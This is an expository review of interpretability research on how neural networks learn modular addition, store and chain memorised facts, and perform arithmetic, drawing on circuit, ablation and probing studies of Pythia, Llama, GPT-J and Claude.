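McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, go further and argue that both are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 after division by 7, it must be one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 after division by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. A neuron that follows a wave picks out a similar list, but it also responds, less strongly, to nearby numbers. At frequency 14 out of 113, the numbers it responds to most strongly are about eight apart. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and the correct answer is where the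 lists overlap.

McCracken and colleagues also prove that if a network picks frequencies at random, the number it needs to give the right answer a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula guarantees that four random frequencies give a lead of more than 0.4 at least half the time, which agrees with the three to five frequencies Nanda and colleagues found. In McCracken and colleagues' experiments, transformers and simpler networks with up to four layers broadly followed this pattern, and replacing neurons with fitted waves often left accuracy intact. But simple networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding learned every available frequency. They found how to cause the switch to every frequency but don't know why it happens.

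This common description is useful, but it covers both the clock and the pizza by leaving out how they combine *a* and *b*, the step where they differ. How a network combines them determines which problems it gets wrong when a researcher removes some of its circles. Whether the two count as one algorithm therefore depends on what the explanation has to predict.

### From small networks to large ones

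Modular addition is an unusually good test because researchers know the whole set of problems, can train a network quickly and can check every answer. It shows that gradual training can produce an algorithm that nobody programmed. Language models also represent numbers partly as positions on circles, but they do not necessarily add in the same way.

There are good reasons to doubt that large models learn as these networks do. Varma and colleagues point out that a sharp jump depends on one cluster of memorising circuits that are learned quickly, another of general circuits that are learned slowly, and nothing in between. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these probably differ widely in efficiency and speed of learning. Improvements would then come at many times, and the total score would rise smoothly.

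The small networks were also trained differently, on the same few thousand problems thousands of times. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) notes that language models usually go through their training text about once, and that the text mixes many subjects and contains duplicates. This leaves no clean set of unseen problems to compare with the training set, so grokking has to be redefined before anyone can look for it in language models.

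Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a theory that describes realistic networks to break down in many small, handcrafted cases. They accept this limitation in exchange for a simple theory of the networks that matter in practice. If they are right, a network with one layer and one task could behave in ways that tell us little about larger networks.

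The closest evidence so far comes from models of intermediate size. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) followed language models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights as they learned five points of English grammar. It divided the test sentences by the models' exposure to them during training. Accuracy rose first on the sentences treated as training examples and only later on those treated as unseen, which resembles the delay in the small networks. However, the models may have encountered the grammatical rule in other sentences, so the delay alone does not show that they moved from recalling examples to applying a rule.

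## What does memorised knowledge look like inside a network, and can it be explained?

The rotation algorithm can replace a table of sums because the sums follow a pattern, but many facts follow no such pattern. Nothing in the word "France" implies that the capital is Paris, and someone who has learned the capitals of a hundred countries cannot work out the capital of another. A language model that correctly completes "The capital of France is" must therefore hold the answer somewhere in its weights.

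### Neurons as entries in a memory

In most accounts, a model stores facts in its MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) compares the formula for an MLP with that of a key-value memory, an older component that stores pairs of number lists. In an MLP, each neuron's input weights act as a key and its output weights as the value. The better the input matches a key, the more of its value the MLP adds to the residual stream. A key-value memory does the same, except that it first scales the matches to add up to one.

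To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and picked ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence openings from the training data that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the openings. In the lower layers the patterns mostly concerned wording. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards the patterns more often concerned subject matter, such as television programmes.

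The researchers multiplied each neuron's value vector by the model's output weights, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a neuron worked as a table entry, its top-scoring token should be the word that followed its strongest trigger in the training text. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10. In higher layers the agreement rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. For one neuron in layer 15, the top-scoring token was "each", and 68% of its fifty strongest triggers came just before that word, as in a sentence about bees and wasps that resemble each other.

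The 3.5% is far above chance, but it means that few neurons pair one input with one next word. The patterns are also broad. A neuron that responds to any text ending in "substitutes" is a heuristic by the definitions used here, although Geva and colleagues call it a memory. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any single neuron. The output was the sum of many contributions, as in the rule machine.

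*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for building an MLP that stores a chosen list of arbitrary facts, without retraining the model that uses it. This proves that an MLP can work as a lookup table, but ordinary training may store facts very differently.

### From a name to a sport

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to explain how a network carries out a lookup it learned in training. The Google DeepMind team studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, keeping only those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Sports suited the study because each answer has hundreds of examples and a first name or surname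 alone rarely identifies the sport.

Working backwards from the answer, the team replaced the output of each attention head and MLP at the last word with its value from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, and measured the direct effect on the logits. Only a few heads and MLPs had a large effect. The important heads mostly read from the last token of the athlete's name, so the sport must already be present in the residual stream at "Jordan" before the model reaches the end of the question.

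The Google DeepMind team divided the computation into three steps. Attention heads in the two lowest layers copy the earlier parts of the name to its last token, so the stream at "Jordan" also contains "Michael". The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn this combination into a representation of the person, from which a linear probe can read the sport. Later heads, especially one in layer 16, move the sport to the end of the prompt, where it raises the logit for "basketball". The team checked this account by replacing or removing everything outside the three steps.

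| Simplification | Correct sports |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Replace everything from layer 16 onwards with a three-way probe built from one head's weights | 98% |
| Also delete the text before the name and the attention heads from layer 2 onwards | up to 94% |
| The same, reading the answer after layer 6 | 85% |

The 100% in the first row follows from the choice of athletes. The selection may also include some lucky guesses, as the team acknowledges, and the 50% threshold only reduces that problem.

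The model looks up the sport whether or not the prompt calls for it. When a name had no text before it, the probe could still read the sport with little loss of accuracy. Selecting the attribute that the question asks for is a separate step, and it is less neat than a database query. The heads that extract an athlete's sport do so even when the prompt asks about something else. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that models recall facts through several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up on the right answer. For example, Jordan's name and the word "sport" each raise the model's score for "basketball".

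A lookup that researchers have located may also be controlled from other places in the network. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describes experiments that changed a stored fact by editing weights in a different place from the one activation patching had identified. An edit may add a stronger signal that overrides the old answer, so a successful edit does not prove that the researcher found the original entry.

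### Where the reverse engineering stopped

The three steps don't explain how the middle one works. Somewhere in five MLPs, with about 50,000 neurons in total, the network turns the two parts of a name into a sport. Some part of the network must respond to the combination, because adding up separate evidence from each part would not work. If it did, the basketball scores of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same sum as those of the invented players Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, so at least one invented player would look like a basketball player too.

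The Google DeepMind team first tried the simplest possibility, that a single neuron recognises a full name by computing max(0, *m* + *j* − 1), where *m* is 1 if the first name is Michael and *j* is 1 if the surname is Jordan. The result is 1 only when both are present. One neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so the team supposed that each neuron recognises many names, each name activates many neurons, and these neurons write everything the model stores about the person at once.

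Several experiments contradicted this hypothesis. Cutting the connections between the MLP layers damaged performance, which should not happen if every neuron works directly from the name. The team also removed neurons one at a time and tested nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall. Mostly different neurons mattered for different facts. The effects of removing neurons were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year he entered the professional league and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.

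A further test measured how much a neuron responds to the combination of first name and surname. The researchers took its average activation for the full name, subtracted its averages for names that share only the first name or only the surname, and added its average for names that share neither. A neuron that responds only to the combination gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and one that only adds up evidence from each name gives 0. Among the neurons that directly affected the answer, a median of about 23% of this quantity arose in the neuron itself. The rest was already present in its input, so earlier layers had begun to combine the names.

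The second hypothesis was that early layers hash each name and later layers store the sport for each hash. Hashing means scrambling a name into a code unlike that of any other name, even one with the same surname. Pure hashing ignores what the names mean, so a probe for sport should do no better than chance until the later layers. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure hashing would not do. However, they did break up most of the additive structure of the names, as hashing requires. The team rejected pure hashing but could find no decisive test of a looser version.

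One neuron in layer 5 was easier to describe because it tended to be more active for baseball players. Removing it raised the model's loss on them from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links". The team stopped after six or seven person-months without explaining how the MLPs perform the lookup. They note that 1,500 facts place few constraints on 50,000 neurons, which is a weakness in their design.

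### Does a lookup have steps to find?

The Google DeepMind team then argued that the failure was to be expected. They started by defining a task as pure memorisation if the answers to past cases do not help with a new one, beyond showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does not help predict which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. A property can be specific to one example, such as being LeBron James, or shared by many, such as having the first name George. In a pure memorisation task, no shared property helps predict the answer, because if one did, past cases would help with new ones.

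A circuit explanation describes how a network computes useful intermediate properties and combines them into an answer. In modular addition, these properties are each number's coordinates on a circle. In pure memorisation, there are no useful shared properties for the intermediate steps to represent. There are only combinations such as "three times LeBron James plus one times Aaron Judge", which restate how active a neuron is for each name. Each neuron is then a small table, and the network's answer is the sum of the tables. The team also trained small networks to map pairs of whole numbers to random labels, to ensure there was no pattern, and found them no easier to interpret than Pythia.

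The argument is sound, but much of its conclusion is contained in the definition. The argument rules out meaningful intermediate properties but leaves open whether the tables have some orderly arrangement. Each neuron might weakly and independently predict the answer, with the network combining these predictions. The team accepts this possibility but sees no efficient way to search through such hypotheses, and doubts that a confirmed one would be very useful. A network could also store an arbitrary fact by linking it to another it has already learned, as people do with mnemonics. The argument gives no reason to expect such links, but they would be meaningful steps if they existed.

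It matters more how many real facts are arbitrary. The plural of an English noun usually ends in "s", so a network that stores the rule needs separate entries only for exceptions such as "children". A person's native language is also partly predictable, because a name like Giuseppe Ferrari suggests Italian even to someone who has never heard of him. If the argument is right, a network should use a shared internal property, the origin of the name, to guess strangers' native languages better than chance, and removing that property should damage the answers for many people at once. The argument predicts no such shared property for the year in which a player joined a league.

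Predicting an athlete's sport falls between these cases. A probe that sees only the last part of an athlete's name does better than an uninformed guess, and the name's cultural origin may give a further hint, but Pythia was far more accurate than the DeepMind team thought such hints could explain. The team calls this mixture "memorisation with rules of thumb". Interpretability should be able to recover the rules of thumb, but the exceptions would still have to be listed.

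### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Even if a single lookup has no steps, a model can chain lookups together, and researchers can look for the link between them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It might also have stored a direct association between Dallas and Austin, since texts often mention the two cities together.

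Because single neurons mix unrelated functions, the researchers trained a stand-in for the model's MLPs that uses 30 million features. Most of these are inactive on any one prompt. They drew a graph of which features raised or lowered which others on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that makes the model name a capital city. The Texas features and the capital-naming group together raised the model's score for "Austin".

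The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features reduced the activity of the Texas features but left the group that names capitals largely unchanged, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the group that names capitals made the model continue with something other than a capital. In the strongest test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas.

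This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, because a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step route works alongside a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, but the experiments don't measure how much each contributes. The researchers suppressed features by pushing them to a negative multiple of their normal value, a stronger change than removing them, so the swapped state may have overwhelmed the shortcut. The case is also a selected success, and the researchers report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

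Results for other models and other facts are less reassuring. In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that models often use shortcuts to answer reasoning questions instead of retrieving the facts the questions depend on, and that strengthening the retrieval improved the answers.

A model can also store two facts and fail to connect them. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave already trained models further training on biomedical and academic facts that the models almost never knew beforehand. One fact might be that a certain gene is active in embryos, and another that a certain drug targets that gene. A test question would then ask which drug targets a gene active in embryos. All six models recalled at least 97% of the individual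 facts, but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the two-step questions.

Dai and colleagues suspected that the models retrieved the first fact in layers where the second lookup could not use it. To test this, they copied the model's representation of the entity in the question from one layer into another and let the computation continue. Copying adds no new information, but it raised accuracy on the two-step questions in every model. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, accuracy on the biomedical facts rose from 12% to 50%. The accuracies after copying are upper limits, because the researchers chose the most effective layers after seeing which ones gave right answers. Even so, the models still got about half or more of the questions wrong. A training method that aligns the late-layer representation with the middle-layer one also improved two-step answers, without anyone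 having to choose layers at test time.

Both results fit a picture in which a table entry may correctly answer the question it was trained on and still be of no use to the rest of the network. Claude may be able to chain facts about Texas because they appear in many forms in ordinary training text, though no experiment here compared the two situations directly.

### Memorised and general computation in the weights

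The Fact Finding team looked for individual entries, while other researchers have tried to separate memorised material from everything else without knowing what the entries are. Henighan and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), studied a tiny network that had to compress long lists of features into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. The network represented each example as its own direction in the compressed space when it had few training examples, and used the directions for features the examples shared when it had many. It did worst on unseen examples when the number of training examples was between these extremes. The experiment shows the change from specific to shared properties clearly, but in artificial data whose features the researchers had chosen.

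Merullo and colleagues' experiment with the loss, described earlier, separates the two in real language models. Removing the rarely used weights harmed arithmetic as well as recitation and recall of facts, but this does not show that the model had stored the sums. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic depends on specialised directions in the weights whether or not the model has seen the particular problem. This would be consistent with a collection of narrow rules, each used on few problems. It would also be consistent with a compact procedure that is rarely needed for ordinary text, or one so exact that slight damage ruins it.

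Deciding which texts a model has memorised is difficult. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) gave 20 models the first 32 tokens of passages from their training data and counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. The rate grew with model size within each family, but differed by a factor of up to a hundred between families. When Chen and colleagues added noise to the activations of an early layer, later layers partly corrected for it, but did so less well on memorised passages. This suggests that reciting a passage depends on narrower and more easily disrupted pathways than writing ordinary text.

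A model can also reproduce a passage exactly by guessing a likely ending. It may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that name is a common placeholder. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) compares the probability of an ending after its own beginning with its average probability after many unrelated beginnings from the training data. If both are high, the ending is common. In the largest models of two families, between 55% and 90% of the passages that the usual method labels as memorised were statistically common by this test. Counts based on reproduction alone therefore overstate how much of a model's output is lookup.

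Morris and colleagues, in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), avoided the difficulty by training models on random strings. These have no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them, and the amount it has stored can be calculated from how much better it does. GPT-style models stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight. On real text, the models memorised until the data exceeded this capacity, then stored less about individual passages and generalised more. A fixed capacity per weight also agrees with a result by Lu and colleagues, summarised in *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), that the number of facts a model could hold grew in proportion to its size.

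OLMo 3, one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, has a version with seven billion weights, and its training data contains about six trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, that version could store about 25 billion bits, or one bit for every 240 tokens, so it cannot have kept most of the text word for word.

The same arithmetic helps explain why the Fact Finding team's search was so hard. Choosing among three equally common sports takes 1.58 bits, so the sports of 1,500 athletes come to about 2,400 bits. In principle, fewer than 700 weights could hold them, while the five MLPs have roughly 250 million. Rules of thumb reduce the number of bits needed further. If a surname made the right sport 80% likely and left 10% for each of the others, the network would need to store only 0.92 more bits per athlete.

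### Entries, mechanisms and documents

One way to explain why Pythia answers "basketball" for Michael Jordan is to list names with their sports, which lets us predict the model's answer for every name on the list. For pure memorisation, such a list may be the only complete account of the lookup, but it is too long to be a good explanation of a whole model.

Knowing how the model retrieves facts lets us make predictions that we can't make from the list alone. If the model combines the parts of a name before it looks anything up, it should have trouble with two people called Michael Jordan, because both give the lookup the same input. The Google DeepMind team guesses that the model either ignores the less famous one or retrieves a blend that later layers sort out using the context. An engineer who wants to read or change the answer also needs to know the mechanism, in particular the layers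 where the sport becomes available and the heads that use it.

Neither account gives the reason that the entry says basketball. For that one has to go back to the training data, and in a simple case the connection is exact. In basic gradient descent, each training step changes the weights of a linear layer by an amount proportional to an error signal *e* multiplied by the input *x* that the layer received at that step. If *W*₀ stands for the starting weights and η for the size of the steps, the finished layer's response to a new input *x* is

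*W*₀*x* − η [ *e*₁(*x*₁ · *x*) + *e*₂(*x*₂ · *x*) + … ]

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) explains that a linear layer trained by gradient descent behaves as a key-value memory whose keys are its past inputs. The layer's output is a sum over all its training inputs, weighted by how closely each one resembles the current input. This fully explains one layer, but the sum has as many terms as there were training inputs, and the inputs to a deep layer came from earlier layers that were also changing during training.

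Influence functions estimate how much a particular output would change if one training document counted slightly more, so researchers can rank documents by their influence. The DeepMind team proposed using them to explain memorised facts without finding intermediate steps. Ruis and colleagues applied them in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using two models with 7 and 35 billion weights and a sample of 2.5 billion training tokens. They compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line.

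Each factual question depended on a mostly different set of documents, and the answer often appeared in the most influential ones. For mathematical questions, usually neither the answer nor the intermediate results appeared in the most influential documents. A document that influenced one problem tended to influence others of the same type, and many of the influential documents showed how to solve such problems with a formula or code. The documents therefore explain a recalled fact well, because one can read the fact in them. For a calculation, they indicate what kind of text taught the method, but not which method the model learned.

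Influence scores are estimates, and a sample of the training data may omit the documents that mattered most. Researchers could instead look for traces of a document inside the model, but these are often faint. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a text was in the model's training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best probe scored 0.78 on one benchmark and at most about 0.6 on two others.

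The direct test is to retrain the model without the document. Tiwari and colleagues did this for 50 passages with a model of 124 million weights, using a separate training run for each passage. They also used a measure that takes less compute and needs only the finished model. Its correlation with the retraining results was 0.71.

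## Do language models add numbers by rules of thumb or by an algorithm?

Researchers cannot tell from training documents which method of calculation a model learned, so they have looked inside pretrained models while the models add and subtract small whole numbers in a single pass, without writing out steps. They disagree about how to describe what they found. Nikankin and colleagues call it a bag of heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe an algorithm much like the one that small networks learn for modular addition.

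### Finding the rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights and two older models, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They did not give any of the models extra training in arithmetic. Most of the detailed results are for Llama 3 8B, and the results for the other three were similar. Each problem applied one of the four basic operations to two numbers from 0 to 300. To find the circuit, the researchers used only problems that the model answered correctly.

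All four operations use the same three attention heads, each of which copies either the first number, the operator or the second number to the equals sign. Addition, subtraction and division each need three more heads, and multiplication needs 17 more. The MLPs then compute the answer at the equals sign, where a linear probe could read it accurately only from layer 16 onwards.

The researchers then measured the circuit's faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the whole model's behavior. They set every part of the model outside the circuit to its average value over all the arithmetic problems, then compared the logit of the right answer with the highest logit. The circuit scored 0.96, where 0 is the score with every part averaged and 1 is the score of the intact model.

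In the late MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high. The researchers plotted each of these neurons' activations on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A neuron that responds to a range of sums appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to the last digit of the first number appears as evenly spaced stripes. From these patterns they drew up a list of heuristics: ranges (such as answers from 150 to 180), remainders (such as a second number that leaves 2 after division by 5), digit patterns (such as a 6 in the tens place), two equal numbers, and, for division, small sets of unrelated answers.

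A program then compared every important neuron with every heuristic. If a heuristic covered 500 problems, the program took the 500 problems on which the neuron had the most effect and declared a match if the heuristic covered at least 60% of them. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one heuristic. This figure depends on the list of heuristics, which contains so many ranges, remainders and digit patterns that even a weakly selective neuron has many chances to match one. The researchers chose the 60% threshold after estimating by hand how many matches were false, and they acknowledge that the types of heuristic reflect what people find easy to recognise.

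Their running example, 226 − 68 = 158, shows why the model needs many rules. One neuron in layer 24 raises the answers from 150 to 180. Suppose that another raises every answer ending in 8. Both neurons then raise 158, 168 and 178. A parity rule can't separate these because all three are even, so the model needs a rule that favours a 5 in the tens place, or a narrower range such as 140 to 160. Narrow rules like this do exist. For example, the ten answers that one addition neuron raises most are the numbers from 250 to 259.

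### Removing the rules

Two ablation experiments tested whether the model depends on these neurons as their labels suggest. In one, the researchers removed all the neurons that matched a single heuristic, such as "the first number is even", then tested the model on 100 problems that fitted the heuristic and 100 that did not. Accuracy usually fell more on the problems that fitted, by an average of 29 points from a starting 95%. The fall was partial because some neurons do not activate on problems that their heuristic should cover, and because other heuristics still contribute to the right answer.

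In the other experiment, the researchers took one problem at a time and removed neurons from several heuristics that applied to it. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. This is the better evidence, because the researchers could use the labels to predict which neurons the model would need, given only the problem and its answer. The result shows that the labels are useful, but not that the neurons work independently of one another.

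Llama 3 8B answers 97% of the additions and 84% of the multiplications correctly. The researchers compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. The ones it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, although the researchers had expected that the model might fail on a problem because too few heuristics covered it. The neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's logit on the problems it got wrong, so the researchers concluded that the heuristics were present but promoted the right answer too weakly. However, the difference was small, and they measured only the neurons' effect on the correct answer's logit. A model answers wrongly when another answer gets a higher logit, so the neurons' effect on the other answers' logits matters as much.

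Nikankin and colleagues traced when the heuristics appear using saved copies of Pythia 6.9B from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually. At each stage, the neurons that lasted to the end accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average, and removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer cut accuracy to almost zero. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. By contrast, the modular addition network memorised its training problems before it developed an algorithm.

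This result has two weaknesses. The copy of the model from step 23,000 was the earliest that did arithmetic well, so the study can't show how the model did arithmetic at first. Even the finished Pythia answers only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions in this range correctly, so its training may not show how a more reliable model learns to add.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark started with how models represent numbers rather than with what single neurons do. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. With short instructions in the prompt, the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right, respectively.

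When the researchers applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 360, waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They added a period of 100, partly because that wave was also strong and partly because people write numbers in base ten. The representations of the numbers below 100 also lay roughly along a line. The researchers therefore proposed that a model stores a number *a* as

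helix(*a*) = *C* × [ *a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), …, cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100) ]

The nine values in brackets are the number itself and its coordinates on four circles. The researchers fitted the matrix *C*, which places these values in the residual stream. With one circle, the formula describes a spring shape, because as the number increases, the point representing it moves along a line while going round the circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

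A model could add two numbers by adding their angles on every circle. For 36 + 59 = 95, the angles are as follows.

| Circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | ends in 95 |

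Unlike in modular addition, the real answer doesn't start again from zero, so the circles alone can't distinguish 95 from 195. The line can.

To test whether models use this structure, the researchers ran GPT-J on an addition problem with the wrong first number, replaced its representation of that number with the helix for the correct one, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. At the best layer, copying in the full activations for the correct number raised it by 8.3, and the helix raised it by 7.2. An approximation built from the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.1, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by only 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the result.

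The helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0, so the representations contain some structure that the helix omits. GPT-J's line also breaks sharply at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. A person who understood place value would have no reason to change method at 100.

### A clock with a missing step

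Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that these models add with the clock algorithm, the angle-adding method known from research on modular addition. They traced it in most detail in GPT-J, whose simpler MLPs are easier to study. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for *a* + *b*, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits.

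The evidence for the answer helix is good. In some layers, this nine-parameter helix described the activations at the last token better than a 27-dimensional summary that did not assume a helix. Formulas made from waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* also described the inputs to 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total. Replacing the real inputs with those formulas kept about three quarters of the performance.

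The researchers couldn't show how the MLPs turn the helices for *a* and *b* into one for *a* + *b*. They suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the small networks. The clock and pizza algorithms both start with numbers on circles and differ in this step, so the evidence supports addition on circles but doesn't establish that the model uses the clock algorithm.

They also found that the answer helix had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. They suggest that Llama's different MLP design is the reason, and say that the clock may be one of several methods working together.

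### Claude's method and Claude's explanation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a different division of labour in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds 36 and 59 along parallel routes. One route estimates the size of the answer, the other works out its last digit exactly, and the model combines them to get 95. The rule machine would work similarly, rounding the problem to 35 + 60, favouring the answers from 91 to 99, and using the last digits to select 95.

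Lindsey and colleagues found features that work like entries in a small table. One responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Finding such a table doesn't rule out an algorithm, because column addition uses such a table too. Column addition carries the ten from 6 + 9 to the next column, whereas the two-route method accounts for it in its estimate of the sum's size.

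When someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the school method, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide. Anthropic's method for tracing the computation captures only part of what the model does, even on short prompts, so the researchers could have missed a carrying step. Even then, Claude's explanation would be incomplete, because it leaves out both routes they did find. Asking a model how it adds therefore can't settle whether it uses rules of thumb or an algorithm.

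### Six months after August

The strongest evidence on how a model combines two numbers comes from questions about the calendar. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months as points on a circle, so it could answer "What month is six months after August?" by rotation. August is at 240°, and adding 180° for six months gives 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or February. The model could also treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Both methods give the same answer, but only the second produces 14 as an intermediate result.

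Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested which method the model uses to add months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. The model's mistakes suggest that it does not add by rotating around a circle. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of them when the sum went past December. A circle has no end, so rotation should work equally well in both cases.

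The researchers used distributed alignment search to find the directions in the residual stream that carry one variable, such as the starting month. They trained it so that swapping only those directions between two prompts changes the answer as expected. For example, if October from "six months after October" replaces April in "two months after April", the model should answer December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting point or the number of steps separately, with at least 93% success on all three kinds of calendar question. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month worked far less often, but they could swap the result. This places the main calculation in that MLP.

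They then moved results between calendar questions and ordinary sums. If they inserted the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, they expected the model to answer February, whatever the question asked. The model gave the predicted answer in at least 40% of cases for months, weekdays and hours. For months, it did so about as often as it normally answers comparable questions correctly.

In the opposite direction, they inserted the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, and the model tended to answer 14. Over 60% of such transfers from months gave the predicted sum, counting answers exactly 100 too large, such as 114. Sums of 9 and 21 both mean September but gave different numbers, which is hard to reconcile with rotation on a circle of twelve, where 9 and 21 would be the same point.

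The transfers also explain many of the model's mistakes. "Twenty months after October" requires the sum 20 + 10 = 30, and subtracting 24 months leaves 6, or June. On questions the model got wrong, 63% of the transfers still produced the correct sum, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how it does this conversion.

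Weekdays fit the account less well. The resulting numbers were four higher than expected if Monday is 1, and a later experiment worked best with Saturday counted as 0. The researchers say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

### Twenty-eight neurons

To find the neurons that do the adding, Feucht and colleagues measured the part of each layer 18 neuron's output vector that lies in the directions that carry the result. They kept the neuron if that part was more than 0.4 times as long as the whole vector. They found 28 for ordinary addition, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. The model uses 16 of them for months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours, plus one neuron outside the set for hours. The table gives the model's accuracy with and without the 28 neurons on calendar questions that move forward by no more than one full cycle.

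| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons removed | All other neurons in layer 18 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The third column is more striking than the second because the model kept most of its ability after losing more than 99% of the neurons in that MLP. But it still answered half of the questions about hours correctly without the 28 neurons, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

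The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, although the calendar has cycles of 7, 12 and 24. Each neuron adds a vector, scaled by its activation, to the plane of one circle, and the vectors in a group sum to one that points to the answer's position on that circle. When the model calculates four hours after 18:00, the sum on the circle of period 10 points to 2, the last digit of 22.

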